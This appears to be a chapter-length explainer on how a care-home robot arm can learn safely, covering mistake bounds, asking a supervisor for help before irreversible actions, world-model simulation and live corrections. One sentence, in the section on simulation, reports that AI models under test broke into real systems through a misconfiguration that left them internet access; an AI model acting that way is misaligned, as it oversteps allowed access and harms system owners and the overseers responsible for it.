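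### When the learner sees the truth only if it acts

If the arm holds on to the mug and nobody comments, it gets no feedback on whether the person was ready. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study this kind of feedback in *Apple Tasting*, named after a taster who learns whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. They prove that, as the number of rounds *T* increases, the best learner's expected number of mistakes either stays constant, grows as √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. For a finite list of rules, it always stays constant, though the constant can be large.

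The √*T* pattern arises if, for example, only one of infinitely many hand positions means that the person is ready. A learner that always holds on would never discover that position. If it instead lets go with a small probability *p* each time, then over *T* rounds it wrongly lets go up to *pT* times, and it wrongly holds on in the right position about 1/*p* times before it happens to let go there. The total number of mistakes is smallest at *p* = 1/√*T*, where it equals 2√*T*. In 6,000 handovers that is about 155 mistakes, and half of them are mugs released into hands that weren't ready. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that any set of rules learnable under this feedback can also be learned by a deterministic method, without random tests. That makes the robot more predictable, but it still has to let go sometimes to learn which positions mean the person is ready.

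Control over the order of the cases can help more. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which case to try next, and found four patterns of growth in mistakes, including one that is at most logarithmic. With a threshold on a continuous range, mistakes can grow in proportion to *T* if an adversary chooses the pulls. If the arm instead starts with the strongest pull and works down, letting go each time, it makes only one mistake, which reveals the threshold. A carer could arrange this by asking a volunteer to pull a little less firmly each time. The single hand position gains no such advantage, and the arm still makes about √*T* mistakes.

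A supervisor can remove the blind spot altogether by also saying when the arm could have let go. Without such comments, even abstaining means losing information. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) analyse a learner that takes a small penalty for abstaining and does not see the right answer afterwards. Over *T* rounds, its total loss can exceed that of the best available strategy by an amount that grows as √*T*.

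### What the counts mean for a harm budget

Unlike the budget, a mistake bound sets a limit on total errors that does not grow with the number of handovers. Suppose every wrong prediction is a dangerous action and, as before, 5% of these go uncaught and one in ten of those injures someone. Nineteen mistakes would then mean 0.095 expected injuries over the arm's working life, compared with 0.6 in the first month at a constant error rate. Allowing only two mistakes would lower this to 0.01, but learning could then take up to 181 mistakes and questions combined, or about six a day if they all fell within 30 days. Allowing only one mistake could raise that to 47 a day, nearly a quarter of all handovers.

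These figures depend heavily on the length of the list. With a trillion rules instead of a million, halving makes at most 39 mistakes instead of 19, but if only two mistakes are allowed, the number of questions that suffice rises from 300 to 30,000. A policy that controls a whole arm from camera images has far more than a trillion possible settings. The bounds also don't limit when the last mistake happens, as Li and colleagues point out. A month without errors may only mean that a case the learner would get wrong hasn't come up yet.

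The counts treat all mistakes as equally bad, so a budget of two mistakes allows two deep burns just as it allows two false alarms. The learner of Sayedi and colleagues guesses when few of the remaining rules disagree, however harmful a wrong guess would be. Guarantees against ruinous mistakes need a different approach, but a trainer can already set separate budgets, allowing no mistakes while a hot mug is above someone's lap and a few while it is above the table. The number of questions needed above the lap then depends only on how many different ways the rules behave there. If a million rules behave in only 200 different ways there, 199 questions are enough, provided that one of the 200 is always right.

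## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

Suppose a carer gives the drinks arm a new mug with a twist lid. Turning the lid one way locks it and the other way releases it over the user's lap, and the arm has tried neither. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The learner has two untried actions and cannot tell which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever.

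*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two imaginary worlds to show that a learner can't avoid irreversible mistakes through cleverness alone. In the first, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action B even once leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, A and B are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in must, in at least one of them, lose an amount of reward that grows in proportion to the length of the task.

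Much of the theory of trial-and-error learning ignores mistakes that cannot be undone. Some of it lets the learner start afresh after each attempt. Other work compares the learner only with the best that anyone could still do from the learner's present state, so a robot arm that has scalded someone does perfectly well if it acts as well as possible afterwards. Kosoy points out that methods with such guarantees, if they cover a wide enough range of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

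A supervisor can help a robot avoid a mistake that cannot be undone. For example, the carer knows which way the lid turns and can tell the arm, so it doesn't have to find out by trying the wrong way.

### Measuring the chance of a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. At each step the learner sees the situation and either acts or queries the supervisor. If it queries, it sees the supervisor's action and takes it. The *payoff* of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, and

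regret = supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − learner's chance

If the carer would get through the month without a catastrophe with probability 0.995 and the arm with probability 0.985, the regret is 0.01.

The learner never sees the payoffs. In real life, people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so a handover that went well may have been safe or just lucky. The learner gets feedback only from its queries.

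The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of steps, *T*, increases. Risk accumulates with time, but the learner knows *T* in advance and can follow stricter rules for a longer job. A learner set up for a million steps can therefore have a smaller total risk than one set up for a thousand, although it asks more questions overall.

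To learn anything from an answer, the learner has to be able to reuse it. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the supervisor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If *x* is the present situation and *x*′ an earlier one, then

difference in payoff at *x* between the supervisor's action for *x* and the supervisor's action for *x*′ ≤ *L* × distance from *x* to *x*′

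The constant *L* says how quickly an old answer can become dangerous as the situation changes.

### Why a few questions can be worthless

A learner that asks for help only occasionally may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a problem in which each answer is useful only in a tiny region.

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes the situation, such as how far to the left the user's hand is, and the two actions are "let go" and "hold". The range is split into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to a peak in the middle, as steeply as *L* allows. Because the two actions are equally safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without breaking the rule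 of local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the right action in neighbouring sections.

The damage is greatest with an intermediate number of sections. If there are very few, the learner can ask about each of them. If there are as many as there are steps, the peaks are so low that even a learner that is wrong every time has at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe for *L* = 1. With a million steps, 10,000 questions, 20,000 sections and the same *L*, the learner can ask about at most half of the sections and has to guess in the others. About half of those guesses are wrong, which makes 250,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The learner then has about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the supervisor would have avoided it with certainty.

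The theorem is that if the share of steps with a query falls to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1 as *T* increases, even when the learner knows *L* and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

### Limiting both the number of mistakes and their cost

A carer's correct action is unlikely to change about 10,000 times as the user's hand moves across a tray. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the supervisor follows one policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn. The set qualifies if it has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the situations have enough randomness that an adversary can't concentrate them all in one spot.

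Their algorithm begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole set, and gives each policy the same weight. At every step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability *p*, it queries the supervisor and reduces the weight of each policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. If it has not queried, it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
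3. It searches the stored answers for the nearest situation in which the supervisor chose the proposed action. If that situation is farther away than a set distance *r*, it queries the supervisor. Otherwise it acts.

The weighting method is a version of *Hedge*, a standard algorithm. It limits the learner's mistakes because a policy that keeps disagreeing with the supervisor loses weight until the learner hardly ever draws it. Ignoring approximation error, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most 2 × ln(number of policies on the list) / *p*², so raising *p* by asking at random more often lowers this limit.

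The distance check limits how bad each mistake can be. When the learner acts without asking, the supervisor has already chosen the same action in a situation no farther away than *r*. By local generalization, the action is then at most *L* × *r* riskier than the supervisor's own choice, even if it is wrong. With the twist lid, the arm has no record of the carer turning a similar lid in either direction, so it asks, however strongly the weighted policies favour one of them. Together the two parts give

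regret ≤ *L* × *r* × number of mistakes

The learner needs the distance check because a single mistake could be fatal without it. It also needs Hedge, or it might make a slightly risky choice at every one of a million steps.

With *n* numbers to describe each situation, Plaut and colleagues choose *p* and *r* so that regret shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and queries grow roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

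| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Most that a mistake adds to the risk | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |

The learner does fairly well in one dimension, where it asks at one step in ten and adds about one percentage point to the supervisor's own risk. In ten dimensions it asks at nearly three steps in four and still adds about 50 points, because the stored answers have to cover the space of situations. With answers a tenth apart, a line needs about ten, but a ten-dimensional cube needs about ten billion. Matching the one-dimensional figures in ten dimensions would require *T* to be 10^42. The drinks arm easily reaches ten dimensions, with three for the position of the hand, three for its direction, and one each for the pull, the tilt of the mug, its fullness and its temperature.

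The list of policies, each with its own weight, can also be very long. With the one-dimensional settings, a set of VC dimension 1 needs up to 410,000 policies, and a set of VC dimension 10 needs up to about 10^56.

### A threshold with the constants included

For situations described by one number, Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm whose guarantee includes the constants. It suits the rule "let go if the pull is at least *t*". When the pull can vary continuously, an adversary can force the learner to make endless mistakes about *t*. Under local generalization, these mistakes need not do much harm, because letting go just below the threshold is almost as safe as letting go just above it.

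The algorithm divides the range into narrow buckets, requests help once in each bucket it encounters, and reuses the answer there. After using a bucket for a certain number of steps, it splits the bucket in half and requests help again in each half when needed. Mistakes can happen only in the bucket that contains the threshold, and each split makes that bucket narrower and the mistakes less dangerous.

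For a million steps and *L* = 1, with pulls scaled from 0 to 1, the formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 with at most 100,000 queries, for any sequence of pulls. The initial buckets are 1/20,000 wide and split after 50 uses. The regret and query figures happen to match those in the table, but here they are guaranteed limits.

The care home's trial is much shorter. If the arm makes one such decision in each of 6,000 handovers, the same formula allows more than 7,700 queries to reach a regret of 0.01. That is more queries than decisions, so the arm might as well ask every time. A guarantee of this kind is useful only over a long period of use.

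### Acting in a world that does not reset

The 2024 model compares the learner with the supervisor on the situations that the learner meets. This leaves out the important harm that occurs when an early mistake leads to worse situations for the rest of the task, which the supervisor would never have faced. The model also measures only safety, so a robot arm that scalds nobody because it never picks up a mug would do well.

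The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. Their learner and the supervisor start in the same state and then follow separate paths, and regret is now the difference in their expected total reward. If the supervisor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, regret grows at every later step.

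The proof has three stages. The first adapts a learning method that needs an answer at every step so that it works with answers at only randomly chosen steps. The second adds the distance check so that the method avoids catastrophe. The third shows that such a method also earns high reward without any change to the algorithm.

The learner can earn less reward than the supervisor because it takes worse actions in the states it visits, or because it visits worse states than the supervisor would have. The limit on mistakes bounds the loss from worse actions. To bound the loss from worse states, the last stage of the proof relies on the learner never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into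 any group of states, such as those in which the user is unhurt. They conclude that at each step the learner is almost as likely as the supervisor to be in a good state.

Summing this small shortfall over *T* steps gives a regret of roughly *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), and the number of queries grows at the same rate. With a reward of at most 1 per step, the regret and the number of queries after a million steps would each be about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. The learner would lose up to 3% of the possible reward in the first case and up to 53% in the second. The result shows that safe learning without resets is possible in principle, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting it with recorded demonstrations so that queries don't have to cover the whole space.

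### Fewer questions in a finite world

Two methods from 2019 need far less help because they assume a finite number of states. Kosoy's learner can *delegate* a step to the supervisor (Kosoy's term is "advisor"), who then acts in its place while it watches. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the supervisor behaves. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

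Before each action, the learner checks the other hypotheses it still considers plausible. It acts only if the supervisor might have taken the same action under every one of them, and otherwise delegates to the supervisor. Kosoy assumes a "sane" supervisor, who never enters a trap and who, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The rule is safe under this assumption because no action such a supervisor might take is a trap.

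Delegating also gives the learner information. If it delegates because one hypothesis rules out the action it had in mind, and the supervisor then takes that action, the learner can discard the hypothesis. Kosoy's model discounts future rewards instead of stopping after *T* steps, but if *T* is the effective horizon of the discounting, delegations grow as *T*^(1/4) and regret as *T*^(3/4). For a million steps, that is about 32 delegations. Kosoy's learner can also surpass the supervisor, since it approaches the best possible policy even if the supervisor only sometimes acts optimally, whereas Plaut and colleagues' learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the supervisor.

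The figure of 32 leaves out the number of hypotheses, *N*. Both of Kosoy's bounds include a factor of *N*^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and a billion for a million. The method therefore suits a machine with a few well-understood uncertainties, such as which of ten lids a mug has, but not an arm that works from camera images, which will probably never encounter exactly the same state twice.

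*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) uses another kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and requests a *rollout*, a record of what happens when that policy runs for a while. For a large class of problems with traps, the learner's regret over *T* steps grows as √*T*, and the number of rollout steps grows only as the logarithm of *T*. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and about 14 rollout steps. But the regret bound also depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, and according to Plaut and colleagues both quantities grow in proportion to *T* in the worst case. Rollouts are also harder to provide safely than advice. A carer can say which way to turn a lid without turning it, but a rollout requires running the policy, which should happen away from the user in case the policy is wrong.

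### When similar situations need different actions

Local generalization is the most important assumption. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a simple set of policies. Suppose there are 100,000 sections, the same action is correct in all but one unknown section, and any mistake is fatal. A learner that can ask 10,000 questions has at least a 90% chance of never asking about that section, and over a million steps it will almost certainly encounter the section.

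Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor description of the spots, and a better description would place them far apart. The learner must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, but it doesn't have to construct that description itself.

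That is still a lot to ask. To a camera above the tray, a mug with a locked lid and one with a loose lid may look identical. If the arm's measure of distance is based on the image, it will treat the loose lid as familiar and act without asking. The proof assumes that the learner measures distance perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem. (Other methods do without distances by having the learner assume the worst among the explanations it still finds plausible.)

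Even where the assumption holds, *L* may be large. Suppose letting go is safe when the pull is just above the right threshold, but almost certain to drop the mug when the pull is weaker by a hundredth of its range. Then *L* is at least about 100, and the one-dimensional regret for a million steps rises from 0.01 to 1, which guarantees nothing. By the same formulas, returning to 0.01 would take 10^12 steps, or nearly 14,000 years for the care home's arms at 200,000 steps a day. A spill-proof mug would be a better solution, because it reduces *L* directly by making it less dangerous to let go slightly too early.

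How well learners recognize when to ask for help is partly an empirical question. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests this with simulated experts in a range of environments. The learner has no contact with the expert during training and must then decide when to hand over control under changed conditions. This is harder than the situation in the proofs, where the learner can use every answer to decide when to ask next.

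### When the answer is wrong or late

Regret compares the learner with the supervisor, so it doesn't measure how safe the supervisor is. If the carer has a 5% chance of causing a serious burn over the trial, an arm with zero regret has the same risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest that when there is no supervisor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the technology.

Even when a system sends the right question and waits for the reply, a good supervisor can give the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas, in which a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Several human drivers also passed the bus,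 and there was no crash.

A slip like this can have lasting effects if the learner stores the supervisor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that the supervisor always gives the same answer in the same situation, and their learner would treat the wrong answer as a precedent for similar buses. If the supervisor entered a trap even once, Kosoy's learner would discard the true hypothesis, which gives that event zero probability. A sensible precaution is to ask a second person before storing an answer that permits a dangerous action.

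The models also assume that the answer arrives before the learner has to act. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes delayed answers during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited longer for a reply and added to the congestion.

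The bounds limit the total number of queries but not how many come at once. The same things tend to be unfamiliar to all machines that share a policy, so queries are likely to arrive in bursts. If the care home buys new mugs, all its arms may send queries on the same morning, and some of the people who could answer may be busy helping residents. Staffing therefore has to allow for the busiest hour as well as the daily average.

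A robot arm that stops to wait for help may be holding a tilted mug above someone's legs. If it makes ten decisions a second, an answer that takes three seconds arrives 30 decisions late. The arm should therefore ask while the mug is still on the table, and it needs a fallback action, such as setting the mug down, for questions that arise later. A learner that always has a safe fallback may not need a supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows this for a learner that can always decline to act without penalty. But the arm may have no safe fallback halfway through a handover, when the user's fingers are already on the mug.

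## Replacing live mistakes with simulation

If the arm has no safe fallback halfway through a handover, it should first practise that moment in simulation, where it can drop the mug repeatedly without scalding anyone.

A person can correct a mistake in simulation instead of on the real machine if the simulator reproduces both the situation that leads to the mistake and what happens next. Gripping a mug too low is relatively easy to simulate because rigid objects follow well-known mechanics. Spilled tea is harder, and a user who flinches as the mug arrives is even harder.

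Simulation is harmless only if it is isolated from real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed tests in which AI models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them with internet access and they broke into real systems. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the incidents.

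### Simulators built by hand

A physics simulator uses equations to calculate how objects move, based on values such as mass and friction that an engineer enters. A policy can come to depend on those exact values and fail when the real ones differ. *Domain randomization* changes the values from one practice attempt to the next, so that the policy learns to work across a range of them. It should then also work with the real values if they fall within that range.

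Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *TRANSIC* to teach a robot arm four steps in assembling a small table. They multiplied the mass and friction of the objects by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and also varied gravity. One policy learned by trial and error with perfect knowledge of where everything was. A second policy then learned to copy 10,000 of its successful runs for each step, using only data that real cameras and joint sensors could supply. A policy moved directly to the real arm succeeded in an average of 11% of trials across the four steps. Randomization and artificial noise in the sensor readings raised this to 36%.

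Engineers can only vary in simulation what they think of and know how to model. Jiang and colleagues list four kinds of mismatch that remain between simulation and reality: what the cameras see, the robot's shape, how precisely its joints follow commands, and the physics of contact.

### World models learned from recordings

Physics simulators have particular difficulty with liquids and soft materials, as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) notes in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The alternative is a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given action, so engineers don't have to specify how a liquid such as tea pours. To test a policy, a program gives it a predicted image, passes the policy's action to the world model, and repeats the process with the next predicted image.

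The team further trained Veo, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots. The resulting model predicts what four cameras will show over eight seconds. The team used it to compare eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked these and later predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

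Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, also found that rankings remained valid even though their model did not reliably show realistic contact with objects. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes rankings as useful where the predicted rates are wrong. A ranking helps an engineer choose which policy to install, but applying a harm budget requires the actual rate of dangerous actions.

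Several world models generate videos in which failed grasps succeed, which is a less cautious error than predicting too many failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced this problem and cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, in tests that used a conventional simulator in place of the real world. *PlayWorld* (2026) learned from a robot's unsupervised play, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

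*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for a world model that also learned how attempts fail. The comparison covered six policies, each in the same 90 real sessions. The model received the actions each policy had chosen in reality, which made its task easier. When a policy reacts to predicted images instead, errors can compound.

### Do simulated failures match real ones?

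A world model can predict the right number of failures but the wrong kinds. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, mainly against a conventional simulator. It sorted failures into bad plans, such as reaching for the wrong object, and bad execution, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Repeating the reference runs gave a difference of 6 points.

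The models were even worse at showing which step of a task goes wrong. In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size, and 66% of its reference attempts failed as it grasped the small block. In one world model's videos, that figure was 6%, and most failures happened later, as the robot put a block down. An engineer who relied on those videos would have tried to fix the wrong part of the task.

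Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. Most worryingly for safety, the world models underestimated the change in 95% of comparisons. When a bottle was turned another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. In such a model, a drinks arm might pass every test with the mug's handle turned one way, and the videos would show little sign that it fails with the handle turned slightly further.

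Researchers have used world models to find real dangers. The Gemini Robotics Team edited pictures of ordinary scenes to add hazards, then ran a policy in the worlds generated from them. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a human hand beside the block. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

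These examples show that such a search can find hazards worth fixing before anyone is at risk, but the team doesn't report a detection rate, so we don't know how many hazards it misses. The same world model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. It had the most trouble with contact and small objects, and the arm's riskiest moment, when the user's fingers close on a handle, involves both.

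### Labels for accidents that never happen

A world model can also show a supervisor dangerous behaviour that nobody has to perform. This is the idea behind ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It has three steps:

1. A world model learns from recordings how the world responds to actions.
2. A program searches the world model for imagined sequences that are worth asking about. The supervisor labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the labels. This step repeats until the supervisor is satisfied with the predictions.
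3. The learner chooses its actions by using the world model to predict their results and the reward model to score them.

The program looks for four kinds of sequence. The first is sequences for which predictions differ most between several copies of the reward model, because labelling these provides new information. The second is those with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The third is those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply more examples of danger. The fourth is those least like anything the supervisor has already labelled.

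An unrestricted search would produce nonsense, such as a mug passing through a table. The program therefore looks for the sequence with the highest value of

usefulness of the label + *λ* × log(probability of the sequence in the world model)

A large *λ* keeps the sequences realistic, and a small one allows stranger cases. For the drinks arm, the search could produce a sequence in which a mug tips over someone's lap, which a careful carer's demonstrations don't include.

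In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But simulated users supplied the labels, and the world model learned from random actions. On a real robot arm, random actions could injure someone before the user is asked the first question. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations by an expert instead.

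In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people in a three-dimensional computer game. The learner had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, instructed to stay safe, spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena and produced about 15,000 recordings. Rating the imagined behaviour took only ten hours. Contractors drew 700 curves, each scoring a short clip moment by moment from −1 to 1, with negative scores close to the edge.

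To act, the learner simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and planned again. It collected two of the three apples on average. A standard trial-and-error learner collected all three, but it fell off more than 900 times even in its safest training run. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the arena's size, and all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

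When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and collected new ratings, the trained learner was about as safe as before. The world model therefore did not need to be trained on accidents. The contractors' low scores for approaching the edge were enough to keep the learner away from it.

Some dangers come without such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly. The drinks arm has the same problem whenever it lets go of a mug. The researchers suggest recording similar accidents with low stakes, such as dropped plastic cups, in the hope that the world model will generalize. A carer could record spills of cold water over an empty chair and rate the simulated versions as if the water were hot and someone were sitting there.

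The method still needs people to operate the real system for many hours. A carer could steer the arm with no user nearby, which is much safer than letting an untrained policy steer it. But 160 hours covered one small arena with simple controls, and Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to predict how many hours a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

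A robot arm that causes no injuries in simulation may still cause them in reality, and the risk depends on how often the simulator is wrong. Let *ε* be the simulator's error per step in *total variation*, meaning that for any state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most *ε*.

Now imagine the simulation and reality running side by side from the same starting point, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step they stay in identical states with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The chance that they separate at some point within *H* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*, which is never more than *Hε*. As long as they haven't separated, an injury happens in both or in neither, so

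difference between the real and simulated chance of harm ≤ *Hε*

Estimating the chance of harm in a 1,000-step handover to within 1 in 10,000 requires *ε* to be below 1 in 10 million. Even an error of 1 in 10,000 is large, since 6,000 handovers could then include an average of 0.6 injuries that the simulation did not predict.

Such a figure is hard to confirm. Even if every disagreement between simulator and reality were obvious, showing with 95% confidence that *ε* is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million steps without a disagreement. The care home's arms would need 150 days to complete that many steps, and they would have to run live. Comparing accident rates directly is no quicker. If the Gemini Robotics Team's 1,600 real trials had all passed without an accident, that would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 530.

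This worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic. Total variation treats all differences alike, so a simulator that always places the mug a tenth of a millimetre too far left can have the largest possible error and still predict every spill correctly. The bound also assumes that any disagreement could decide whether someone gets hurt.

A more careful version multiplies each step's error by how much a wrong prediction at that step could change the chance of later harm. Suppose that for 950 steps the mug is above the table, where a wrong prediction changes that chance by at most 1 in 1,000. In the last 50 steps, near the user, it could change the chance from 0 to 1. The limit falls from 1,000*ε* to

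(950 × 0.001 + 50) × *ε* ≈ 51*ε*

and an *ε* of about 1 in 510,000 is then small enough. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the last 50 steps, so a builder should put most of the effort into simulating those.

A simulator can also be wrong in a safe direction. If it makes mugs more slippery than real ones, the arm will probably have fewer accidents in the care home than in the simulation. Domain randomization doesn't need the correct friction value either, as long as the policy works across a range that includes it.

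### People react to the machine

The last 50 steps are also the hardest to simulate, because they involve a person. Recordings contain few accidents with people, and the people recorded were reacting to the policy running at the time. They may behave differently around a new policy.

Suppose recordings of a slow arm show that users pull their hand back at the last moment in 1% of handovers. A faster policy startles people, and they now pull back in 5%. A simulator built from the old recordings still uses 1%, so it is off by 4 percentage points at that step, which is 400 times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for the whole handover. More recordings of the slow arm would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it for the faster policy. People's behavior also changes when the policy stays the same. After a hundred successful handovers, a user may reach for the mug without looking.

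Researchers do build simulated people for some purposes. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a simulated operator built from a recording of less than five minutes of a real person steering a robot. The simulated operator finds similar moments in the recording and bases its action on what the person did then. A helper policy learned in simulation to make small corrections to this operator's movements. It then assisted real operators without further training.

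Simulating a person from recordings works when an operator steers the robot towards a clear goal, because the helper only has to adjust what the operator is already trying to do. But a user simulated this way would have no sensible response to a splash of hot tea unless the recording contained one. Simulated supervisors have a similar weakness. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that common models of when a supervisor intervenes don't match real people.

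A builder can measure people's reactions more safely by giving volunteers an empty mug and running the new policy at its intended speed. Volunteers who know the mug is empty may startle less easily than someone expecting hot tea. The builder should repeat the measurements whenever the policy changes noticeably.

### Fixing the remaining errors with live corrections

TRANSIC uses live corrections to make up for the simulator's inevitable errors. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policy on a real arm while an operator watched. When the arm was about to make a mistake or got stuck, the operator took over with a hand-held controller. A second policy, called a *residual policy*, learned the difference between the arm's position before and after each correction. It added that adjustment to the original policy's action, and a separate small network learned when an adjustment was needed.

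The operator made 1,043 corrections in 227 recorded attempts:

| Step | Recorded attempts | Corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 20 | 62 | 35% | 100% |
| Reach for and grasp a leg | 100 | 434 | 60% | 95% |
| Insert the leg into its hole | 90 | 489 | 15% | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 17 | 58 | 35% | 85% |

Average success rose from 36% to 81%. Two methods that retrained the whole policy on the corrections reached 43% and 46%, and Jiang and colleagues found that these methods tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation. Inserting the leg took the most corrections and still failed more than half the time. With only 20 trials per step, all these percentages are rough.

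At the 114 corrections a month in its harm budget, the care home would need more than two months to collect the average of about 260 corrections per step. Jiang and colleagues collected theirs faster because their policy made several mistakes in each attempt, which would be unacceptable with a user in the chair.

Later work tries to reduce the number of corrections needed. *GeCo-SRT* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 60 recordings with corrections for each of four tasks, such as picking up a cube and inserting a plug. The method mainly corrects how the robot interprets the shapes it sees, and reuses what the robot learns from one task in the next. Policies trained in simulation succeeded in only 3% of real trials. After corrections, the average was 50% when the robot learned each task separately and 63% when it learned them in sequence. The paper's reproduction of TRANSIC reached 38% on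 the separate tasks.

Experience with a similar task can replace many corrections. After learning to pick up a cube, the robot stacked cubes with 40% success from ten recordings, compared with 43% from 60 recordings without that experience. Experience with a very different task, plug insertion, reduced success from ten recordings to 17%, compared with 27% with no earlier task. As the robot learned later tasks, its success at stacking fell by an average of 72% of the original value. An arm that has passed its safety tests with mugs would therefore need to repeat them after learning to hand over plates.

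Both methods learn from corrections in batches, so the robot can repeat a mistake until the next round of training. The method in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) updates the residual policy after every episode in which the operator takes over. That could prevent some repeated mistakes, but a bad correction would also take effect sooner.

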